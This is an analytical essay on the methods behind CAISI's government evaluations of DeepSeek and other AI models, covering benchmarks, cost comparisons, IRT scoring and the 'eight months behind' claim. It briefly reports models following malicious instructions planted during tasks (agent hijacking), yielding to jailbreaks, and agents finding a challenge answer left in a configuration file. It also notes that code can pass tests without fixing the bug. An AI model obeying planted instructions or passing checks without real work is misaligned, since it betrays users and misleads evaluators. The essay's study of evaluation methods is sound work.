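# How Method Choices Shape Government Evaluations of AI Models

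## What government model evaluations are and where judgment enters them

A government evaluation of an AI model is a series of tests that a public body runs on the model, usually to publish a verdict. Most of the models tested are large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants. Evaluators measure how well a model performs, what it costs to use, how easily an attacker can use it to cause harm and, in some cases, what it tells people about politics. The United States and the United Kingdom each have a permanent office for this work, and Taiwan, Sweden and China have also produced tests. Legislators, buyers and newspaper readers usually see the result as a short claim, such as that a Chinese model is eight months behind the frontier (the most capable models at the time). Such claims depend on evaluators' decisions about what to test, what to compare the model with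 and how to score it, many of which they make before they have any data.

### One task, from prompt to score

Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules that let evaluators compare models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the AI testing unit of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce, uses SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real past bugs in open-source software. In one task CAISI describes, a program contains an assertion, a line of code that halts the program when a condition does not hold. The assertion fails in certain cases because keys and values overlap, and the bug report suggests removing the duplicates.

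The evaluator gives the model that description as its prompt, along with a copy of the code from before anyone repaired it. A language model only produces text, so software called agent scaffolding picks out the commands in that text, runs them and feeds the output back to the model as more text. The loop continues until the model submits a repair or uses up its allowance of tokens (a token is a short word or a piece of a longer one). An automatic grader then restores the test files to their earlier state and runs the unit tests, small programs that check whether the code now behaves as it should. If they pass, the task counts as solved. CAISI has run 498 such tasks, and a model's score is the percentage it solves.

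Even this simple procedure leaves many choices to the evaluator. When CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, it allowed 500,000 "weighted" tokens (some kinds of token count more than others) on SWE-bench Verified and a million on two other benchmarks. It noted that its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in scaffolding, token budget and system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the task). METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, called an earlier DeepSeek model "very sensitive to the scaffolding we used" in its *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025). CAISI controlled scaffolding and budgets to keep its models comparable, which is fair in one sense but less clearly so if the common scaffold suits one model and hampers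 another. The evaluator also wants the bug fixed, but the grader checks whether the tests pass, and CAISI has pointed out that code can pass them without fixing the bug.

DeepSeek V4 Pro is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its weights (the numbers set by training) and run it. CAISI could therefore run the model on cloud processors with the settings DeepSeek recommends, whereas an evaluator of a closed model depends on the developer for access. To rule out a faulty set-up, CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's published result on a science benchmark.

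The Chinese model V4 Pro solved 74% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks. That score is hard to interpret alone, so evaluators compare it with the score of a reference model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 81% and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini solved 73%, so V4 Pro trails or leads depending on which of these American models the evaluators choose.

### Who tests, and on whose instruction

The British and American offices both began as an "AI Safety Institute" in November 2023, around the time of the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. In 2025 the British government renamed its office the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and the US Commerce Department renamed its institute CAISI. Their early work was technical. A policy paper, *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), lists the American institute's initial projects as measurement research, safety evaluations, and guidelines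 for evaluating models and reducing risks. It also mentions that the British institute had released an open-source platform for evaluations. CAISI now uses that platform, Inspect, as the scaffolding for its own agent tests, and NIST lists joint work by the two offices among its news.

Comparing American models with Chinese ones became an explicit duty in July 2025, when the White House published America's AI Action Plan. The plan's text, reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI laws and policies as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), directs CAISI to research Chinese frontier models and, "as appropriate", publish evaluations of them "for alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship". The phrase "as appropriate" leaves publication to someone's discretion. The White House also named the country and the harm in advance, as governments do when they have a specific worry, so CAISI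 did not arrive at the category by surveying the failures of models from all countries.

The instruction appears in the plan's section on free speech and American values, just below an order to remove references to misinformation, diversity programmes and climate change from NIST's framework for managing AI risk. Researchers at Georgetown University's CSET noted that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation. Even so, the same short list of actions removed some subjects from those the government describes as AI risks and added another.

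*CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, NIST's announcement of the first DeepSeek results, says CAISI's remit covers the capabilities of American and "adversary" AI systems, the adoption of foreign AI, the state of international competition, and the security vulnerabilities and foreign influence that might come with adversaries' systems. NIST also describes CAISI as industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing commercial AI, and as part of its effort to advance American leadership in the field. These duties give CAISI an interest in how its comparisons turn out, which is a reason to look closely at its methods but doesn't show that any particular number is wrong.

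### The September 2025 report on DeepSeek

CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek on September 30, 2025, about two months after the Action Plan. It tested three DeepSeek models (R1, the later R1-0528, and V3.1) and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). It used 19 benchmarks, some public and others that CAISI had built privately with universities and federal agencies. Ticong (2025) reported in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that the evaluators ran DeepSeek's models from downloaded weights rather than through the company's online service.

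NIST arranged the findings under six headings. On performance, the best American model beat V3.1, the best of the three DeepSeek models, on almost every benchmark, and it solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and cybersecurity. On cost, one American model did similar work for 35% less on average. Two headings concern security. Agent hijacking means slipping malicious instructions to a model while it carries out a user's task, and DeepSeek's most secure model was 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow them. Jailbreaking means using a trick of wording or format to make a model answer a request it should refuse, and DeepSeek's models also did far worse on this. The fifth heading is Chinese Communist Party narratives, and DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many of them as the American reference models did. The last is adoption, where downloads of DeepSeek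 models on model-sharing platforms had grown by nearly 1,000% since January 2025.

These are different kinds of claims. Once the tests exist, whether a model solved a programming task is close to a plain fact. Someone has to define "use" before claiming that a model "costs more to use," and decide what is accurate before calling a narrative "inaccurate and misleading." The download count does not describe the models themselves, but it affects how much the other findings matter.

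The trade publication MeriTalk quoted CAISI's statement that including models in the report does not "assert their superiority over any other model", and its admission that the measurements have known methodological limitations. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reported a less cautious reaction, that the evaluation "confirms what people have long warned". CAISI (2025) went on to test Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, in December 2025. It evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in spring 2026 and then GLM-5.2 from Z.ai, also of Beijing. For GLM-5.2, CAISI (2026) used the developer's own results alongside its tests.

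### How much evidence is enough

Evaluators can observe an agent being hijacked in a simulation, but somebody has to decide whether such observations are enough to conclude that the model is unsafe for a government office. Philosophers of science have argued over that kind of decision since the mid-twentieth century, mostly with examples from medicine and manufacturing.

Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that accepting or rejecting hypotheses, which is part of a scientist's job, requires ethical judgment. No hypothesis is ever completely verified, so a scientist who accepts one must have judged that the evidence was strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be, and weighing that is an ethical judgment. For example, we want very high confidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient,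 but we need less before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

If CAISI wrongly concludes that a DeepSeek model is unsafe, agencies and firms give up a useful product and DeepSeek loses business it deserved. If it wrongly concludes that the model is safe, AI agents that use it leak passwords. A defence ministry and a small software company will weigh these errors differently, so no single standard for how much evidence is enough will suit both.

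An observation of just this kind led the philosopher Richard Jeffrey to the opposite conclusion from Rudner's. Nothing in the hypothesis "this vaccine is free from active polio virus" settles what the vaccine is for, argued Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*. A doctor may want to give it to children and a vet to pet monkeys. Jeffrey relied on a standard rule for rational choice, which is to take the action with the highest expected value. Suppose that acting on a true hypothesis brings a benefit *b*, acting on a false one brings a harm *c*, and doing nothing brings neither. If the hypothesis has probability *p*, acting is worthwhile when

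*pb* − (1 − *p*)*c* > 0, that is, when *p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*).

The probability must exceed one half if the harm and benefit are equal, and 0.999 if the harm is 999 times the benefit. The vet may be near the first case and the doctor near the second, so a scientist who declares the hypothesis "accepted" will serve one of them badly. Jeffrey advised scientists to stop accepting and rejecting hypotheses, and instead to report *p* and let each user apply their own values.

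Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that reporting the probability as *p* means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is *p*, which again requires a value judgment. Jeffrey answered that scientists should no more accept that hypothesis than any other, but he considered the objection one of the strongest against his view. He also conceded that his proposal needs a satisfactory theory of probability and that it looks nothing like ordinary science, in which textbooks print Maxwell's equations without a degree of confirmation. Steele later defended Rudner's conclusion for policy advice in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, arguing that advisers must make value judgments for pragmatic reasons, partly because of the form in which they have to communicate their results.

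Jeffrey's advice works well for government evaluations up to a point, and CAISI partly follows something like it. CAISI gave V4 Pro an overall capability score of 800, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 28 points, and readers can set their own thresholds against that. But someone still has to choose the hypothesis to which a probability is assigned. SWE-bench Verified and PortBench both count as software engineering benchmarks, for example, but they give different pictures of how V4 Pro compares with Anthropic's Opus 4.6. V4 Pro trailed by five points on SWE-bench Verified, 74% against 79%, and by sixteen on PortBench, 44% against 60%. PortBench tests whether models can rewrite software tools in a different programming language. CAISI could measure each gap more precisely by rerunning the benchmarks, but that wouldn't show which gap better represents software engineering. Users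 with unusual needs can't correct for the choice of tasks afterwards either, because they can't reweight results for tasks that weren't run.

Rudner's argument does not go this far either. He mentioned the familiar claim that scientists bring in values when they choose their problems, but he thought it too weak to rely on, because opponents could reply that such choices come before science begins. Heather Douglas extended the argument to the earlier stages of research. Inductive risk, a term from the philosopher Carl Hempel, is the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas 2000) argues that the same risk arises well before the final verdict, when researchers choose a method, classify what they have observed, and interpret it. Public officials never see most of those earlier risks, so they cannot weigh them in the way Jeffrey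 wanted.

Douglas's most telling case concerns dioxin, a toxic pollutant. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study in which they dosed rats with dioxin for two years and then examined slides of the animals' livers for tumours. A pathologist reread the slides for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and a team of seven did so in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. The tumour counts differed each time, and the seven disagreed among themselves and resorted to majority votes. Even careful pathologists can disagree because some growths are borderline, and they will tend to understate the danger if they read all of these as benign or overstate it if they read them all as malignant. Hiding which rats had received the higher doses would normally help, but pathologists could recognise those rats from liver damage visible under the microscope. Maine relaxed its dioxin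 regulation after the 1990 reading.

More data would have reduced the statistical part of the uncertainty, at roughly $3 million for a study of 200 rats. Evaluators of AI models can usually afford more runs than that, but they still face the problem of classification. Someone deciding whether a chatbot's evasive answer about Taiwan repeats a party narrative is in much the same position as the pathologists, and may well recognise which country's model wrote the answer.

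### Contestable, biased and mistaken

Using values at these points does not justify reaching whatever result one likes. Douglas agrees with Hempel that "I want X to be true, therefore X is true" remains a bad argument. Concern about the consequences of an error may properly affect how much evidence one demands, but it cannot replace the evidence. Disputes over government evaluations tend to blur this difference, so it helps to have three words for what can be wrong with a finding.

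A mistake is a failure by the evaluator's own standard. For example, CAISI found that agents had come across the answer to a cybersecurity challenge in a configuration file, where someone had left it by accident. Nobody defends that, and people can agree to correct it without changing their values. A choice is contestable when competent people with the same information could make it differently and give reasons, as with a budget of 500,000 tokens or a borderline growth. Showing that another choice would have changed the result is useful because it shows that the result is sensitive to that choice, but it doesn't yet show that the evaluator was wrong. A choice is biased when the evaluator makes it for the sake of the result, or applies a rule to one side's models for a reason that would no longer apply if the two sides changed places.

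A biased choice and an unbiased one can produce the same number. For example, an industry with a stake in the outcome requested the 1990 slide reading, and the result suited that industry, but the pathologists were also applying new categories that their field had adopted in the 1980s for clarity. Motive alone cannot settle whether the reading was biased. It would help to know what the pathologists had committed to before they looked at the slides. CAISI states that it committed to its benchmark suite for V4 Pro in advance and did not pick benchmarks by their results. This answers one charge of bias, but the suite remains as contestable as before. Several contestable choices that all favor the same side are harder to dismiss. They are evidence of bias, and the strength of that evidence depends on how many choices there were and how easily each could have gone the other way.

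Five choices matter most in the published government evaluations. The first is which models the evaluator uses for comparison, since that determines whether a score of 74% makes a model look ahead or behind. The second is which tasks to include and how much weight to give each. The third is whether to measure cost as the list price per token or the total price of a finished task, which can rank two models in opposite orders. The fourth is how to test for harms, including which behaviours to cover, whose propaganda counts, and whether to test a model alone or with its provider's filters. The fifth is what to publish, when, and who writes it, which the evaluator or the ministry above it decides.

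## Cost: how CAISI decided which models are cheaper

CAISI has published two findings on cost, with opposite results. In September 2025 it found that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones. In May 2026 it found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than an American model of similar ability. The reversal takes some work to interpret because the models and their prices had changed in between, and CAISI also summarised the two comparisons differently.

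### The 35% finding of 2025

NIST reported that a single American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek V3.1 for similar performance, on average across 13 benchmarks. Axios identified that model as GPT-5 mini, the smaller and cheaper version of OpenAI's GPT-5. Equivalently, V3.1 cost about 54% more than GPT-5 mini, since work that costs a dollar on V3.1 would cost 65 cents on GPT-5 mini on average.

NIST's heading for this result used the plural for both sides, saying that DeepSeek models "cost more to use than comparable U.S. models". Its announcement doesn't explain the choice of GPT-5 mini, but the other American models in the report would have been poorer matches for V3.1. In scores that CAISI printed again in its Kimi K2 evaluation, V3.1 solved 55% of SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 solved 63% and gpt-oss only 43%. GPT-5 was also far more expensive per token. *AOT* (2025), a paper on planning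 chemical syntheses with language models, lists GPT-5 at $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and DeepSeek-V3, the family V3.1 belongs to, at $0.56 and $1.68. At those prices DeepSeek would have been cheaper than GPT-5 unless it used more than twice as many tokens. So DeepSeek probably cost more than GPT-5 mini but less than GPT-5, which most people would have thought of as its American rival. I still think GPT-5 mini was a sensible reference, because a buyer who is content with V3.1's quality has no need to pay for GPT-5.

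In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Eric Hartford, a developer of uncensored open models, complained that DeepSeek's models "allegedly cost more per token (no methodology provided)". This misstates the finding. CAISI compared the cost of reaching similar performance, and a model with cheaper tokens can still cost more on that measure if it uses more of them. The complaint about methodology is accurate for NIST's announcement, which gives the percentage without the method.

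### Weighted tokens

CAISI also counts tokens in a special way when it tests agents, and this count is easy to mistake for a price. At each step of an agent's work, the scaffolding sends the model the whole conversation so far. The same text therefore goes in many times, and a budget that counted every repetition in full would mostly measure repetition. CAISI's 2025 report introduced "weighted tokens" to deal with this, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the formula:

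weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

Suppose an agent reads 200,000 tokens of new material and another 2 million tokens of repeated text, and writes 50,000 tokens. Its total input is 2.2 million tokens, so it has used 50,000 + 46,000 + 44,000 = 140,000 weighted tokens. That is well within the 500,000 CAISI allows on SWE-bench Verified.

CAISI uses the weights to decide when a run has to stop, although they resemble a price list in which output is expensive and repeated input nearly free. For the 2026 dollar comparison, it used the developers' own prices. The same budget in weighted tokens can cost different amounts with different models. At those prices, 500,000 tokens of pure output would cost $2.25 with GPT-5.4 mini and $1.74 with V4 Pro.

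### The 2026 procedure

CAISI explained that it chose a reference model for V4 Pro by starting with American models and removing any that performed significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token. Only GPT-5.4 mini remained, and its overall capability score was close to V4 Pro's.

CAISI gave no numerical threshold for "significantly". GPT-5.4 mini's output tokens cost 29% more than V4 Pro's and its repeated input tokens cost five times as much, but its new input tokens cost less than half as much. CAISI must have judged that these differences roughly balance, but did not publish its rule for combining them. With a slightly looser or stricter threshold, the comparison might have included two American models or none.

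The filter also conflicts with the measurement that follows it. CAISI compared the cost of finished tasks, which is a good idea because price per token can mislead, but it had already used price per token to decide which models to include. An American model with expensive tokens might have cost less per task because it needed very few of them, but the filter would have excluded it.

CAISI then compared the two models' average cost on the tasks that both solved. This keeps quality equal, since a model that gives up early would otherwise look cheap, but it discards much of the data on benchmarks where the models often fail. Each model solved about 32% of CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of cybersecurity challenges, so at most about a third of those tasks can count, and they are presumably the easier ones. On the three mathematics contests, each model solved at least 90% of the problems, so nearly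 all of them count. The comparison excludes all failed runs, including any in which the agent used its whole budget.

CAISI excluded two of the nine benchmarks from its cost comparison. It excluded PortBench because that benchmark gives partial credit for the share of hidden tests a program passes, and CAISI's cost method can't yet handle partial credit. It excluded ARC-AGI-2, which tests abstract reasoning, because of technical problems with the GPT-5.4 mini run. Neither reason is related to which model was winning, but these were the only two benchmarks in the suite whose tasks are not public, so the cost finding is based only on public ones.

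Of the seven remaining benchmarks, three are mathematics contests and two are sets of science questions. Only SWE-bench Verified and CTF-Archive-Diamond involve agents, although agents account for the large bills. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, a study of eight models on SWE-bench Verified, found that agentic coding tasks consume about 1,000 times as many tokens as coding questions in a chat. Counting benchmarks gives a high-school mathematics contest the same weight as a set of agentic programming tasks.

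CAISI's last step was to convert tokens into dollars. It had run V4 Pro on its own cloud processors, so its figures show what DeepSeek would have charged, not what CAISI paid. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of the seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. CAISI gave no average across the benchmarks, so there is no 2026 figure to compare with the 35% from 2025.

### A worked example

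Both developers charge separate prices for new (uncached) input, cached input and output. Cached input is text the provider has received before, and the provider can charge less for it because it stored its earlier processing. Per million tokens, CAISI used $1.74 for V4 Pro's uncached input, $0.0145 for its cached input and $3.48 for its output. For GPT-5.4 mini, it used $0.75, $0.075 and $4.50, respectively.

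In an agent job with 2 million cached tokens and 50,000 output tokens, those tokens cost $0.203 with V4 Pro ($0.029 + $0.174) and $0.375 with GPT-5.4 mini ($0.150 + $0.225). If the agent also reads 200,000 uncached tokens, that adds $0.348 for V4 Pro and $0.150 for GPT-5.4 mini, making GPT-5.4 mini cheaper, at $0.525 against $0.551. With only 50,000 uncached tokens, V4 Pro is cheaper, at $0.29 against about $0.41. The two cost the same at roughly 174,000 uncached tokens.

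More generally, with uncached input *U*, cached input *H* and output *O* in millions of tokens, V4 Pro is cheaper when

0.99*U* < 0.0605*H* + 1.02*O*.

GPT-5.4 mini therefore suits jobs that take in a lot of new text and write little, such as summarising long documents. V4 Pro suits jobs that need long answers, or agents that repeatedly reread the same files.

All of this assumes that both models use the same number of tokens, which they rarely do. In the *AOT* tests, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 had identical prices, but on one set of problems R1 averaged about 12,100 output tokens and solved 89%, while V3 averaged 1,200 and solved 86%. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* found that even a single model's runs on the same task can differ by up to 30 times in total tokens. However, a model that uses many tokens can still be cheap to run. On *GISA* (2026), a benchmark for agents that search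 the web, DeepSeek-V3.2 was among the heaviest users of tokens, with nearly 600,000 input tokens per question in its main chain of reasoning alone, but a question cost only $0.26.

CAISI compared end-to-end expense, so its result doesn't assume that the models use the same number of tokens. On a science question with a short prompt and a long answer, almost all the cost is output, and V4 Pro's price per output token is 23% lower. To be 53% cheaper on a benchmark of such questions, V4 Pro would also have to write about 40% fewer tokens. CAISI published the cost per task but not the token counts, so readers can't tell how much of each gap comes from prices and how much from token use.

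Relative list prices hardly changed between 2025 and 2026, even though CAISI's cost result reversed. OpenAI's list prices for GPT-5 mini were $0.25 per million input tokens and $2.00 per million output tokens. Compared with the *AOT* prices, DeepSeek's uncached input cost 2.2 times as much as the small OpenAI model's in 2025 and 2.3 times as much in 2026. Its output was 16% cheaper in 2025 and 23% cheaper in 2026. If CAISI used similar prices in its first report, most of the change must have come from the price of cached input, the number of tokens the models used, or the different benchmarks and method of summarizing the results.

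### How quickly the prices changed

Four days before CAISI published its evaluation, DeepSeek offered a 75% discount on V4 Pro until 5 May and permanently cut the price of cached input to a tenth of its previous level, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek cuts V4-Pro prices by 75% and slashes API cache costs* (2026). CAISI's cached price of $0.0145 matches the permanent cut, since it is a tenth of the $0.145 launch price for input that The Next Web gives. CAISI did not apply the temporary discount.

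Each decision is reasonable, but each greatly affects the result. At the earlier cached price, the job with 50,000 uncached tokens would have cost $0.551 with V4 Pro instead of $0.29, and GPT-5.4 mini would have been cheaper. With the discount, V4 Pro would have been cheaper everywhere. DeepSeek made the discount permanent about three weeks after CAISI's report, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek to make permanent 75% price cut on flagship V4‑Pro* (2026), and then listed all three prices at exactly a quarter of those CAISI had used. Because the prices fell in the same proportion, anyone can update the result by dividing V4 Pro's costs by four. On the benchmark where V4 Pro had been 41% more expensive, it becomes 65% cheaper, and its best result goes from 53% cheaper to 88% cheaper.

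By September 2026, DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* listed a newer version of V4 Pro with separate peak and off-peak rates. The peak price of cached input was three times the price CAISI had used, while uncached input had become cheaper and output slightly more expensive. Without token counts, nobody can update CAISI's percentages to reflect these changes. The table applies each set of prices to the two example jobs and keeps GPT-5.4 mini at its May 2026 prices.

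| Model and prices | 200,000 uncached tokens | 50,000 uncached tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, as used by CAISI | $0.525 | $0.413 |
| V4 Pro, as used by CAISI | $0.551 | $0.290 |
| V4 Pro, after the 75% cut | $0.138 | $0.073 |
| V4 Pro, September 2026, peak | $0.550 | $0.352 |
| V4 Pro, September 2026, off-peak | $0.275 | $0.176 |

For the first job, which model was cheaper in September depended on the time of day. American prices were also changing. Axios' *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero* (2026) reports that OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest model for high-volume work, by 80% three weeks after launch.

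### Other ways to count cost

Newspapers mostly compare prices per token, because anyone can look them up. The same Axios article put DeepSeek's V4 Flash at about 28 cents for an amount of output that costs $25 on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and called this a 99% discount. Price per token works well for choosing between companies that host the same model, since the number of tokens should be about the same whoever runs it, but the service may still differ. *DeepSeek Debrief 128 Days Later*, by the research firm SemiAnalysis, points out that a host can reach almost any price per token by making users wait longer, slowing down the output or shortening the text a model can take in. Between different models, price per token makes a wordy model with cheap tokens look cheaper than it is to use.

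A company that runs thousands of agent jobs will care more about the cost per solved task with failures included, because it pays for those too. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) defines this as the expected cost of one attempt divided by the probability that the attempt succeeds. A model that charges 10 cents an attempt and succeeds one time in five costs 50 cents per solution. A model that charges 40 cents and succeeds nine times in ten costs about 44 cents per solution, so it is cheaper despite its higher price per attempt. If a model never solves the problem, the cost is infinite. The formula assumes that attempts are independent. In practice, someone also has to identify which attempt worked, which is easy with unit tests but expensive with legal advice. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, where both of CAISI's models failed about two-thirds of the time, this measure could give quite different results from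 the one CAISI used.

Prices per token matter much less to an organisation that runs an open-weight model on its own machines, because it pays for processors by the hour. Hartford's essay argues for this arrangement because no data leaves the building, and a government office that can't send documents to DeepSeek's servers has little use for DeepSeek's price list. *EverMine* (2026), a study of AI agents in investment research, priced a small open-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen series by the hour because the list price seemed too high for how researchers usually run it. Four processors at 1.60 yuan an hour each, for a little over 24 hours, came to about 154 yuan, or some $22. The bill is the same whether the machines are busy or idle, so the cost per query is lowest with steady, heavy use. V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, needs far more hardware than the Qwen model, and for an office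 with a few hundred queries a day, running it might cost more than any of the prices above.

Other buyers want the cheapest model and setting that meets a fixed standard, such as 70% on SWE-bench Verified. CAISI's procedure comes close to this by choosing a reference model of similar ability and counting only tasks that both models solve. But CAISI ran V4 Pro at its "max" reasoning level and GPT-5.4 mini at "xhigh", and more reasoning uses more tokens. A buyer with a lower standard could save money by reducing either model's reasoning level, perhaps more with one than with the other.

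Whichever measure one uses, it is too broad to say that Chinese models are cheaper. OODA Loop's *DeepSeek's new AI model is by far the cheapest of well-known models* reports estimates by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which put the average cost per test at 3 cents for DeepSeek's V4 Flash, 86 cents for Moonshot's Kimi K3 and $1.86 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Kimi K3 therefore cost nearly 29 times as much as V4 Flash, though both are Chinese, while GPT-5.6 Sol cost only about twice as much as Kimi K3.

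### Whether the filter was convenient

The filter's thresholds were undefined and it left exactly one American model, which is reason for suspicion. CAISI said it had committed to its benchmark suite in advance, but it didn't say this about the filter, and it knew the list prices when it applied the filter. CAISI described GPT-5.4 mini as the most cost-competitive American reference model, so choosing it made V4 Pro's advantage look as small as possible. A comparison with GPT-5.5 would have produced a very different headline, since V4 Pro was cheaper per token even before the discount.

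However, V4 Pro won the cost comparison. If CAISI had wanted to make DeepSeek look expensive, it could have kept the launch price for cached input or reported only the benchmark on which V4 Pro cost 41% more. Instead, it wrote that V4 Pro "is more cost efficient than other models of similar capability". If anything, that overstates the result in DeepSeek's favor, because the comparison included only one other model. The filter may also have helped DeepSeek by removing American models that could have been cheaper per finished task. CAISI seems to have been consistent, since it used a small OpenAI model as the reference both times and published opposite conclusions. I find that more persuasive than the 2026 result alone, because a slanted method can still produce an unwelcome result when the real difference is large enough.

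CAISI took one DeepSeek model, V4 Pro, as given and searched only the American models for the strongest competitor on price. The same search among Chinese models, starting from GPT-5.4 mini, might well have picked V4 Flash over V4 Pro, since Flash cost $0.14 per million uncached input tokens and $0.28 per million output tokens. CAISI's published results for V4 Pro don't include Flash, so it is unclear whether Flash would have been good enough to pass the other half of the filter. The one-sided search is understandable because CAISI had set out to evaluate V4 Pro. But the finding is only about V4 Pro, and a buyer who wants to know which country sells the cheapest adequate model would need a search of both countries' models.

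## "Eight months behind": tasks and weights in the DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation

CAISI's cost comparison treated V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini as about equally capable, based on an overall capability score that CAISI had calculated for each model by combining results from very different tests. CAISI used the same scores for the headline finding of its May 2026 evaluation, that V4 Pro is about eight months behind the frontier. To get that figure, it had to convert a difference between two scores into a length of time.

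### From test results to one score

CAISI combined the results with an approach inspired by Item Response Theory (IRT), a statistical method from school testing that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. Here the test-takers are AI models and the questions are benchmark tasks. Estimates of a model's ability depend on the difficulty of the tasks it solves, which in turn depends on which models solve them, so a computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that together best fit all the successes and failures.

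CAISI used the simplest version, which has one parameter per task. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model solves the task with probability

*p* = σ(θ − δ), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)).

A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. Under the formula, the odds of success (the probability of success divided by the probability of failure) are e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out, and the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in ability. CAISI published the abilities on a scale like the Elo ratings of chess players, where a 400-point gap means ten times the odds of success and a 200-point gap about three times. A gap of *D* points therefore multiplies the odds by 10^(*D*/400).

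| Model | CAISI's score (95% interval) | Odds of success relative to V4 Pro | Chance on a task V4 Pro solves half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1260 ± 28 | 14.1 | 93% |
| Opus 4.6 | 999 ± 27 | 3.1 | 76% |
| V4 Pro | 800 ± 28 | 1 | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 749 ± 46 | 0.75 | 43% |

GPT-5.5's lead of 460 points means that its odds of solving any given task are about 14 times V4 Pro's, not that it solves 14 times as many tasks. On a task that V4 Pro solves 90% of the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed 99% of the time, and on one that V4 Pro solves 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed 61% of the time. Benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks, which makes the difference in percentages look smaller still. For example, on a benchmark with three tasks that V4 Pro solves 99%, 50% and 1% of the time, V4 Pro would average 50% and GPT-5.5 about 69%.

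The one-parameter version assumes that all tasks separate strong models from weak ones equally well. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) describes the common two-parameter version, which gives each task a second number for how sharply success depends on ability. A task with an unreliable grader would get a low second number and count for less. CAISI chose the one-parameter version for its simplicity and strong predictive performance.

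In the one-parameter model, also called the Rasch model, a test-taker's total score contains all the information about its ability. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models* calls this property the sufficiency of sum scores. If every AI model attempts every task, IRT will therefore put the models in the same order as a weighted average would. IRT is more useful when models have attempted different tasks. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) reports from simulations that simple averages can fail badly when many results are missing and tasks differ in difficulty. CAISI fitted its trend to 35 models and 16 benchmarks, and some results were missing, including an abstract reasoning score for GPT-5.4 mini.

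IRT helps with missing data, but evaluators still have to choose how much each kind of task should count. CAISI gave equal weight to five domains (cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and equal weight to each benchmark within a domain.

### From a score to months

CAISI supported the eight-month figure in two ways. It found that V4 Pro performs about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI released on August 7, 2025, eight and a half months before DeepSeek released V4 Pro. It also fitted separate trend lines to the leading American and Chinese models and reported that the American line tends to run roughly eight months ahead.

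Both methods measure how long ago American models were at V4 Pro's current level, not how long DeepSeek will need to reach GPT-5.5. If GPT-5 scored about 800, as CAISI's comparison implies, American models gained 460 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or about 54 points a month. Chinese models may have improved more slowly. *US vs China frontier model Elo over time*, a set of notes apparently read off CAISI's chart, puts DeepSeek's R1 at about 150 in January 2025. The rise from there to V4 Pro's 800 is about 43 points a month, and at that pace 460 points would take nearly eleven months. However, the notes describe the two slopes as similar, and values read by eye are too imprecise to show whether they differ.

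How fast the leading models improve can change the number of months far more than this. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index, estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 index points a year since the first "reasoning" models of September 2024, compared with 6 points a year before then. V4 Pro was about 11 points below Epoch's trend line when it came out, which is a lag of about nine months at the recent pace but nearly two years at the earlier one.

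Most of the uncertainty in the lag comes from the choice of tasks and the rule for counting months. Statistical error matters much less. CAISI gave no interval for the lag itself, but its margin of 28 points on V4 Pro's score equals only about half a month at 54 points a month.

A new release can also change the gap in points without changing the gap in months. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23, 2026, one day before V4 Pro. Without GPT-5.5, the best American model in CAISI's table would have been Opus 4.6, and the lead would have been 199 points instead of 460. V4 Pro would still have matched GPT-5, so the first of CAISI's two methods would still have given eight months.

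CAISI counted only publicly released models, so the lag depends partly on when companies choose to release. If OpenAI had held GPT-5 back for three more months of safety testing, V4 Pro would have looked three months closer without being any better. Unreleased models could make the true gap between laboratories larger or smaller, depending on which side holds back more. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (2026), Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI mention unreleased models as a reason their estimate may be too low.

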